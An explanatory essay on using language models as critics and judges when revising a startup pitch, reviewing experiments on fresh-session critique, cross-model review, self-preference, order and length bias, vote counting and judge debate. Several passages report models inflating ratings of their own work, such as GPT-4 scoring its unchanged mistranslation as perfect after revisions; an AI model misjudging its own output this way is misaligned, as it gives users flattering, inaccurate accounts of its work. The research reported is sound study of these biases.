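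In the first version of the paper, Song tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session beat all the alternatives, but claimed that the ranking held in every run. The fresh session actually came first only in that run, with an F1 of 37.2%. In the second, it scored 25.0%, while the single self-review scored 28.6%.

Song later found a more serious problem in the records. In the third run of the single self-review, 92% of the descriptions of faults appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could no longer confirm that they were a model's output, so he excluded the run, in which self-review had done badly. The fresh session's average lead over each of the three alternatives would have been significant with that run included, but only its lead over the second review was significant without it. The exclusion also raised the p-value for the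 critic with the request from 0.043 to 0.057, although none of that critic's data changed, because the adjustment depends on all three comparisons together.

The other records have no raw model output either, so Song calls them unverified rather than clean. Language could also explain the surviving result, because critics in the drafting session wrote in Korean while many in a fresh session wrote in English. English may help the model reason, but the program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so the English reviews may have lost some credit. The program also counted real faults that nobody had planted as false alarms, so true precision was probably higher than in the table.

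The presentation scripts are the part of the experiment most like a pitch. On these, the single self-review scored 22.1%, the fresh session 20.7% and the second review in the drafting session 14.0%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they give the founder little reason to expect much from a fresh session on its own. They do suggest that if she wants a second review, she should open a new chat rather than ask "anything else?" in the same one.

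Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft. A later one found that 7 of the paper's 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the earlier reviews had missed.

### A different model as critic

A critic in a new session doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it is still the same model, with whatever gaps its training left. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from two other developers as critics in the same experiment. The table gives their F1 scores, with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the work being critiqued, in the last row.

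| Critic | With the original request | With the work alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Using a different model as the critic does not necessarily give better results. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude given only the finished text could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored slightly lower than Claude.

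The benefit appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted the planted errors that at least one of them had found:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, both with the work alone | 85 (56.7%) |
| Claude in the drafting session, and GPT-5.4 with the work alone | 77 (51.3%) |
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude twice, in the drafting session | 53 (35.3%) |

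A fresh Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 21 more errors than two fresh Claude reviews, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). GPT-5.4 may notice different things, or it may simply be better at this task. If it is simply better, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do about as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where Song could make that comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That gap could be chance (p = 0.18), so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different critic or a more capable one.

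The 56.7% is also the highest result from any combination of runs. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, depending on which runs were combined, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the list of planted errors, but it may still have seen it.

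The two models also missed many of the same errors. Neither found 65 of them, more than two in five. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their successes had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common and found 96 between them instead of 85. Some of the extra overlap is unavoidable, because an obvious error is easy for every critic.

Song cites much larger-scale evidence of *correlated errors*, an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, chance would give about 33%. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so two of the best models may be less independent as critics than you would expect of models from different developers.

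The results also varied with the kind of work. On the tutorials, every critic from another developer (at least 30.1%) scored higher than every version of Claude (at most 24.5%), but on code, Claude scored highest when given only the work. Song did not test either pattern for statistical significance.

Critics from other developers also made a mistake of their own by reporting that something the author had mentioned did not exist. By a rough keyword count, this accounted for 136 of their 1,995 false alarms. A founder who names a recent competitor can expect this complaint occasionally, but it takes only a minute to dismiss.

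### Do models favour their own work?

A second model might also help because it didn't write the draft. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for this tendency using summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of two other models and of people 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so with more than 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

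Panickssery and colleagues ruled out some other explanations but did not claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference. The preferences were also unstable, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

In a refinement loop, the same tendency might build up from round to round. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate text, then score and revise their own translations ten times. They defined *self-bias* as the model's score minus the true score, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. For translations from Yoruba, the true scores came from one graduate student, who rated 50 examples per model. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve by the student's ratings.

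One sentence described mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4's version described rats without diabetes that had developed it. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but its version still said that the rats had developed diabetes. The score GPT-4 gave its own output rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

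This is a serious failure, but it isn't clearly favouritism. Xu and colleagues compared each model's scores for its own translations with their true quality, not with the scores it would give the same translations if someone else had written them. Their loop also accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up. Any judge that makes mistakes would look increasingly generous under that rule, because the loop keeps the mistakes that raise the score.

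Some self-preference is also deserved, since a model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answer in maths, they were right about 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. But when the Qwen model's own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

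Both figures can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model's answer is right in 90 of 100 such pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 90 and in 86% of the ten where it is wrong. It then favours itself about 99 times, and its preference is correct in 91% of those cases. Yet it is almost no help in finding its own mistakes, which is where a critic needs to do well. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

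A model that can't solve a problem may choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave its own inferior replies to everyday requests a 37.6% chance of being the better one, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior replies. Across their experiments, the researchers attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. On the everyday requests, the remaining self-preference was close to zero for the smallest Qwen models but reached 11.9 points for one with 32 billion parameters. The researchers found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped.

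These were all older models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Since all the models ranked the same text, a model would not appear biased just because its answers were good. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap shrank slightly when the answers were labelled with the names of the models that wrote them.

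Models can also underrate themselves. In an older comparison, *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the gap between a model's rating of its own answers and other models' ratings of them ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for a small Chinese model.

On the doctors' questions, models preferred their own answers without being told which ones they were. They may recognise their own style. A simpler possible explanation is that a model judges by the same standards it used when writing. If those standards favour starting with a caveat, the model writes answers that do so and later ranks them highly. Ansari and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

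An experiment with no writing style to recognise gives some support to the idea that self-preference comes from the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to each choose 20 story ingredients, such as characters or events, from a list of 200, and then rate one another's selections. The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple program could correctly guess about half the time which of the ten had made a selection. Yet when the models judged blind, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. That result depends partly on leaving out two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores, but a separate analysis with all ten also found no significant self-preference.

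If the cause is partly that the critic and the author share standards, a fresh session won't change that. The founder's critic may find nothing wrong with "we are redefining the future of logistics" because it would have written the same sentence. Only a person or a different model can help, and a different model helps only to the extent that its tastes differ.

### Judging from inside the conversation

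A critic may still be more lenient when it works in the session that produced the draft, for reasons unrelated to taste. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate how likely it was to be correct. The model rated the same code in its original reply, in its next message, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the code. Tests showed which code worked.

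In the new conversation, the model had a 99% chance of rating a working piece of code above a faulty one. That fell to 92% when the model gave its rating in the next message and to 89% when it did so in the reply that contained the code. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty code. Models also rated identical essays about ethical dilemmas as less harmful when the essays appeared as their own earlier replies.

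Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model's code replaced the model's own. So a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on ready-made examples could miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the full effect requires both the model's own work and that work's position in the conversation.

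This is better evidence for critiquing in a fresh session than Song's experiment, but it only covers ratings. A critic that scores a paragraph too high can still list the same faults as one that scores it accurately.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied corrections. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, such as "The answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model then continued. Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

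```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn
                  / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)
```

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own answer rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to fix the mistake but did not use it. Tsui attributes this to training data, in which written answers almost never contain a correction.

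The errors in this test were planted, and the models were asked only to continue a text, not to review it. Tsui also tested natural errors, by taking mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and moving them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case separating the critic from the author wouldn't help. Tsui also limits the claim to the position of the error in the conversation, because the experiment can't show whether the model treats the text as its own.

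The reverse worry is that an author will resist good corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to include a certain word or avoid commas, and paired each with an edit that a program had confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time in its original conversation, while a model from another family rejected it 20.4% of the time in a new conversation. The 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, and favouritism would have made the author reject the fix more often than the other model.

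Another model classified the authors' 39 rejections and found that 38 named a flaw in the edit and one expressed a preference for the original. The study used only mid-tier models, and the outside models differed in strictness, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Guey and Bougault also warn that their sample could miss effects smaller than about 13 points. The study used fixes that a program could verify, so it doesn't show how an author would react to "your second paragraph is dull". Even so, it suggests that the author can handle a list of confirmed corrections without a fresh session, and that isolation matters more when a model looks for faults than when it fixes them.

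### Leaving out the names

A fresh session doesn't hide the author from the critic if the user opens it with "another AI wrote this". In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Compared with scores given without a label, the "your own selection" label raised ratings and the "another language model" label lowered them.

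Although this result seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that a statement of authorship had little influence, both studies allow for a small effect. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of a scale from one to seven, and half a point is 5% of a scale from zero to ten. Telling a critic that another model wrote the text may make it harsher, but not necessarily more accurate.

When models discuss a question, labels showing which answer is whose can instead make them too willing to adopt another model's answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model answer questions, then showed each copy its own answer and another copy's, and let it answer again. On medical questions, a Qwen model that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without the labels, it switched 51% of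 the time and kept its own answer 49% of the time.

The labels pushed models towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, and towards themselves in only two. Removing them also improved the balance between good and bad changes of mind. In the Qwen example, models gave up right answers 64% less often but corrected wrong ones only 15% less often. Choi and colleagues used small models and questions with right answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a discussion of a pitch. Removing the labels takes no extra work, though. If the founder asks a model to weigh a critic's objection against the author's reply, she can call them "comment A" and "comment B".

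### Telling the critic what the work is for

The case for isolating the critic is strongest where a model would otherwise rate its own work, or review it a second time, in the conversation that produced it. None of these experiments shows that an isolated critic finds more faults in an essay than a model asked once for a critique in the drafting session, and none compares either with a human critic.

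Isolation also has a drawback, which Song's experiments were poorly suited to measure. Withholding the original request appeared to do no harm. GPT-5.4 scored the same either way, and the other three critics scored 2 to 5 points higher without the request, although none of these differences is reliable. But most of the planted errors were false, contradictory or confusing statements, which a critic could find without knowing what the user had asked for. The experiments did not include work that was accurate and clear but unsuited to its purpose.

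For a pitch, that may be the most important fault. The same 500 words could address investors, customers or future employees. A critic that has to guess the audience might ask for a price list, a technical specification or a paragraph on working hours, each reasonable for a different audience. It might also recommend explaining the financial terms, which is unnecessary for an investor.

The founder can avoid this without handing over the drafting conversation. Her original request may contain her hopes for the text, such as "make our growth sound impressive", and a critic could take these as a standard to meet. A short brief gives the critic the purpose without the persuasion:

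```
Reader: an investor who has never heard of the company.
Purpose: to get a first meeting.
Limit: 500 words.
Facts: two pilot cities; revenue up 40% in those cities.
```

She should write the brief before the first draft, because a brief written later may describe what the draft already does. The line of facts gives the isolated critic information it would otherwise lack, so it can object if the pitch claims three cities. The brief itself is untested, but it resembles the condition in which critics saw the original request, and that condition gives some reason for caution. Critics with a list of requirements may check the text against the list and look less closely at everything else.

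A critic without the brief can still test whether the pitch is clear. The founder can give a fresh session only the pitch and ask what the company does, whom the text is for and what the reader is meant to do. The investor won't have seen the drafting conversation either, so if the critic answers wrongly, the pitch is probably unclear. The founder can learn this without asking for an opinion of the pitch's quality.

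## Choosing between versions with model judges

The critic has found two faults that the founder accepts, and the author has fixed them. The founder now has three pitches: the incumbent (A), the revision (B) and a merger of the two (AB). She has to choose one based on model judges' opinions, and how she asks for them can change which version wins.

### Scores, pairs and rankings

A judge can score each version alone, pick the better of two, or rank all three. Scoring takes only one call per version, but it doesn't help choose between the pitches if the judge gives all three 8 out of 10.

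In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the formats by counting how often a judge's preferences among answers from seven models matched those stated by people. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and for Vicuna 7B, a small early model.

| Preferences matched (%) | Scores, 5 levels | Scores, 100 levels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summaries | 68.9 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4, open questions | 63.3 | 68.0 | 78.2 |
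| GPT-4, dialogue | 67.3 | 67.5 | 80.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, summaries | 51.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, open questions | 55.0 | 57.4 | 50.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, dialogue | 57.1 | 53.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-4's judgments were closest to people's when it compared two answers directly. Ties may explain part of the advantage over scoring each answer separately, since two answers that both score 4 out of 5 show no preference to check against people's. Vicuna did not benefit from direct comparison, where it did about as well as random guessing.

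Judges can be more easily swayed by style when they compare two answers directly than when they score each separately, which matters for choosing between revisions. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then changed in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. Judges comparing the pair called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

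These were four older open models. Their scores were steady when the tone became more confident, but they may also stay the same after a small improvement, and most revisions are small. Comparing versions in pairs therefore seems better when the versions are close, as long as the founder doesn't rely on the judge to declare a tie.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of versions. Three versions make three pairs, or six calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and ten versions make 45 pairs, or 90 calls. The verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating AB and AB beating A. Having the judge rank all the versions together avoids both problems, but the order of presentation then affects the result more. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges with CALM, which changes something irrelevant and checks whether the verdict changes.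 With three or four answers to choose from, most judges kept their verdict less than half the time when the order changed.

### What a rubric adds

A written rubric helps most when it names things a judge can look for. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven models, one of them in two modes, against expert judgements of long texts. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised average agreement with the experts from 54.8% to 70.8%. On pairs of creative texts, agreement barely changed, from 57.7% to 57.8%, and on the content of scientific surveys it fell from 58% to 49%.

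A judge can check whether a pitch meets a criterion such as "states how much money the company wants", but "is compelling" only restates the question the judge was asked. This may be why rubrics helped so little with creative writing.

Even with a detailed rubric, a model judge can score some criteria well and fail on the most important one. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a model judge and a patent attorney scored the same drafts on five criteria. Their scores correlated at 0.717 overall, and most closely on the quality of the figures. On the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects, the correlation was only 0.103. Because the study used one attorney, there is no way to tell how much a second attorney would also have disagreed with the first.

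Judges also give high scores to responses that cover a lot of material but barely answer the question. In one example from Chen, Dong and colleagues, a chemistry question asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed that problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

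The founder could use her rubric to check minimum conditions, such as the facts and the word limit, and then ask the judge which version would make this investor more likely to agree to a meeting. If the judge scored only the items on the rubric, it would give no credit for a strength nobody had thought to list, such as a good opening.

### Order, length and news of a revision

A model judge may change its preference when two versions swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner did this on 24% to 53% of pairs. On creative writing, Chen, Dong and colleagues found rates from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5.2 at 46.0%.

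A judge's verdict contains almost no information if it changes when the order of the two options is swapped. On questions with known answers, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a judge's first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when its choice stayed the same after the swap, and 47% to 51% of the time when it changed.

The best remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the versions the second time, and to count contradictory answers as a tie, which keeps the current version. This produces many ties. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's judgments were ties. But when the paper's five judges did prefer one version, they agreed on which was better 85% to 100% of the time.

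Shuffling the versions takes less work and stops one version from always getting the position that judges favour, but it can't show which verdicts depended on position. With three judges and three versions, the founder can use the orders A-AB-B, AB-B-A and B-A-AB, so that each version appears once in every position. She should also replace the names with neutral labels and reassign them for each judge, since "AB" shows that the text is a merger.

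Estimates of *length bias* depend heavily on the test. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues cut correct maths answers down to the bare result, about two tokens, and left wrong answers with their full reasoning, about 139 tokens. In 31.3% of cases, a judge that had picked the correct answer switched to the wrong one. Changing the order of the answers gave a switch rate of 12.9%, but that test used ordinary chat answers. A pitch would never be as short as two tokens, and it might be reasonable for a judge to favour a maths answer that shows its working.

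Ye and colleagues made a gentler change, lengthening the weaker answer without adding information. The verdict changed in 2% to 12% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with at most 3% when the judge repeated the comparison unchanged. These figures are probably the better guide for comparing versions of one pitch.

One of Tripathi and colleagues' prompts told judges to ignore length, but they still tended to favour wordier answers when they compared pairs. The founder can instead require every version to have between 480 and 500 words. That leaves little difference in length for the judge to reward, though none of these experiments measured the benefit of equal lengths.

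*Refinement-aware bias* is a change in verdict when the judge knows that a text is a revision. Ye and colleagues asked judges to score refined answers to general questions, first alone and then together with the original answer and the refinement history:

```
bias = score with the history / score without it - 1
```

| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −5.48% |
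| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −3.22% |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +1.19% |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +1.35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +1.69% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +2.22% |

Ye and colleagues write that judges consistently scored refined answers higher when they knew about the refinement, but two of the six judges scored them lower. The largest change was 0.29 points, which is small, though two versions of a pitch may differ by less. The judges also saw the weaker original, so the test can't separate the effect of the word "refined" from the effect of comparison with a weaker answer. The judges are from 2024, and newer ones may react differently. An easy remedy is to leave out the revision history and never call the versions "original" and "improved".

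The founder can also ask for *reasons before the ranking*. A model writes its answer in order, so reasons that follow a verdict can't influence it. The measured benefit is modest. When Ye and colleagues told judges to work out their own answer before comparing the two they were given, accuracy rose by 0.8% to 7.0% of its starting level. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its agreement on creative writing from 61.1% to 63.8%, but lowered its average over all tasks from 57.6% to 52.5%.

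A judge's reasons let the founder see when it has misread the pitch, but they won't necessarily reveal a bias. Ye and colleagues found that judges never mentioned the refinement as a reason for their scores.

### Counting a panel's votes

Several judges can rank the versions separately, and the founder then needs a rule for combining the rankings. The *Borda count* gives points for every place, not only the first. With three versions, a judge's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one:

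```
points(version) = sum over judges of (number of versions + 1 - rank)
```

Suppose the first judge ranks the pitches A-AB-B, the second AB-A-B and the third B-A-AB.

| Version | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| AB | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each version received one first-place ranking, so counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. A wins the Borda count, and no judge ranked it last. A also beats each of the other versions head-to-head, by two judges to one.

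A Borda count can favour a compromise, which matters when one candidate merges two others. Suppose three of five judges rank the pitches A-AB-B and the other two rank them AB-B-A. A gets 11 points, AB gets 12 and B gets 7, so AB wins although most judges put A first. If the founder removes B, which nobody ranked first, A beats AB by three votes to two. When the Borda winner differs from the majority's favourite, she should compare the two directly. The autoreason loop uses Borda counts, and its tests of panel size and voting rule are covered in the account of the whole loop.

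Averaging scores is simpler than a Borda count, but one faulty judge can distort the result more. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show mathematically in *RoPoLL* that under standard polling, a single corrupted judge can shift the result without limit. Real scales limit the shift, but a judge that gives 1 out of 10 because it refused the task still lowers the average to 5.7 when the other two judges give 8. In a Borda count with three versions, one judge can put a version at most two points ahead of another.

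### Why copies of one model are not independent jurors

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right 71% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60% however many judges there are.

Three calls to one model are close to the second case. When Ye and colleagues repeated chat comparisons, their model judges gave the same verdict on 86% to 93% of them, so extra calls have little random error to average out. Extra calls also can't correct preferences that all the calls share, including any preference for the model's own style.

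For averaged scores, a standard formula shows how much a shared error costs. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, then n judges are worth

```
n / (1 + (n - 1)·r)   independent judges
```

With r = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 and seven are worth 1.75. Adding more can never bring the figure above 2.

Judges from different developers also have similar preferences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that on subjective criteria they agreed with one another more than with people. A panel's unanimous preference for a pitch may therefore reflect only what the models have in common.

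Weak judges can cancel the benefit of a varied panel. Chen, Su and colleagues' mixed panel matched people's preferences on 75.4% of pairs of answers to open questions and 74.1% of pairs of dialogue replies, while GPT-4 alone matched 78.2% and 80.9%. They then tested the candidate judges without using human labels. A judge had to keep its verdict when the order of the answers changed, prefer a relevant but plain answer to a polished irrelevant one, and be more confident on easy comparisons than on hard ones. A panel of the models that passed matched 78.2% and 81.6%, about level with GPT-4.

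Majority voting also fails when most judges are lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that checked feedback on faulty programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any output that at least four judges objected to reduced it to 2.8%. This rule suits checks for definite faults, such as a wrong figure in the pitch, but on matters of taste, four objections may mean only that the pitch is unusual.

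### Debate among judges

Model judges can discuss their scores, as a human jury would. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries with human scores. One copy of a model played a strict judge and another a lenient one. Each scored the text, then for four more rounds saw the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of their last scores.

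The table gives averages over six models. Rank correlation is 1 if the method puts the texts in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Mean score, essays | Rank correlation, essays | Mean score, summaries | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| One judge | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
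| Debate, two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient judge | 2.90 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.409 |

The strict and lenient pair gave lower scores than a single judge and agreed less with people. On the essays, the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 points above the human average and the strict one 0.75 below it. Their debate ended 0.59 below, closer to the strict judge's score than to the midpoint of about 0.33 below. Hiding the numerical scores, so that the judges exchanged only reasons, made the results worse.

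Song, Kim and colleagues mainly blame the strict role, and they are clearly right about the level of the scores. But the order of the versions matters more to a refinement loop than the level of their scores. On the essays, the strict role alone left the order almost unchanged, while a debate between two neutral judges lowered the correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, so the discussion itself seems to have done more harm there than the strictness. On the summaries, neither the strict role nor the discussion did much harm alone.

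Most of these judges were small (the open models had at most 27 billion parameters), and the largest Qwen model ranked the texts slightly better after a neutral debate. Other work favours debate more generally. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove, within their mathematical model, that debate amplifies correct judgements compared with fixed panels. But *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that debate produces a shared bias once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold.

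Which effect is stronger may depend on the judging format. In Chen, Su and colleagues' tests, a debate between two copies of GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 73.7% of pairs of answers to open questions, compared with 60.8% for GPT-3.5 alone. When the same methods scored summaries on five levels, the debate agreed with people 56.9% of the time and the single judge 68.4%. Until someone tests debate on close versions of one text, separate votes are the safer choice, and they cost less.

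### How far judges agree with readers

A Figure for how often a model judge agrees with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. Four studies allow this comparison. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined news summaries, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* examined answers to questions about culture. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers emotional support from chatbots, which is close to advice. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) provides a contrast because its labels are more clear-cut. In the table, kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

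| Work and raters | Judge with people | People with each other | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, experts | 0.55 | 0.76 | Correlation |
| News summaries, crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.62 | Correlation |
| Answers about culture, task quality | 0.42 | 0.47 | Correlation |
| Emotional support, soothing | 0.63–0.72 | 0.80 | Kappa |
| Emotional support, reframing | 0.63–0.72 | 0.69 | Kappa |
| Emotional support, endorsing | 0.63–0.65 | 0.40 | Kappa |
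| Proposed scientific laws, validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | Kappa |

The two rows on news summaries describe the same judge, Qwen2.5 32B, and the same 1,600 summaries, but different raters. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't rating at random, but the three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Larger judges' ratings were closer to the experts' but no closer to the crowdworkers'. The experts' figure of 0.76 is probably too high, because they saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. Their agreement on another measure rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, while the crowdworkers, who rated once, reached 0.49.

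The judges appear to beat the experts on endorsing, but the comparison is uneven because the study compared each judge with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone. On soothing and reframing, ordinary people agreed with the experts less (0.53 and 0.51) than the judges did, so a judge may be a better stand-in for a specialist than for the general public.

Model judges agree less with people on subjective criteria. For the answers about culture, agreement between judges and people was 88% of the human level on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

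Studies of creative writing mostly measure how often a judge picks the text people preferred from a pair, where guessing gives 50%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports an average of 53.9% for 14 judges. Chen, Dong and colleagues found a range of 51% to 64% for newer judges, but they used part of the same collection, so their result is not independent support. In their tests, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, less than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which uses stories from Reddit, reports 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78% for models trained on readers' preferences. The two collections differ in their texts and their readers, so the higher figures don't show that the judges had improved.

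Evidence on design is more limited. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge's scores correlated with the average scores of three human raters at 0.575 for generated images, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for invented acronyms. The raters also agreed with each other most on the images, which had a target to match. Outreach messages are the closest of the three to the founder's pitch.

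Model judges can even reverse the experts' ranking. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. On a scale like the one used to rate chess players, a Qwen judge rated the human reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. A founder who wrote one of her candidate pitches herself should not use a panel of such judges to compare it with a model's version.

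A single verdict from a model judge is therefore weak evidence when versions of a pitch are close. Stronger judges now exist, but GPT-5.2's result is a reason to test them before relying on their verdicts.

### Testing the panel before trusting it

The founder can find out whether a panel shares her readers' preferences with an afternoon of human work.

1. Choose two people who resemble the intended readers, here investors, and record who they are. As Narayanan's results show, agreement with one group may say nothing about another.
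2. Collect 40 pairs of pitches like those the loop will produce, including close ones. Remove the labels and shuffle the order.
3. Have each person pick the better pitch in every pair, without discussion. At four minutes a pair, this takes each of them under three hours.
4. Run the panel on the same pairs, with the exact prompt and voting rule that the loop will use.
5. Compare the panel's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other.

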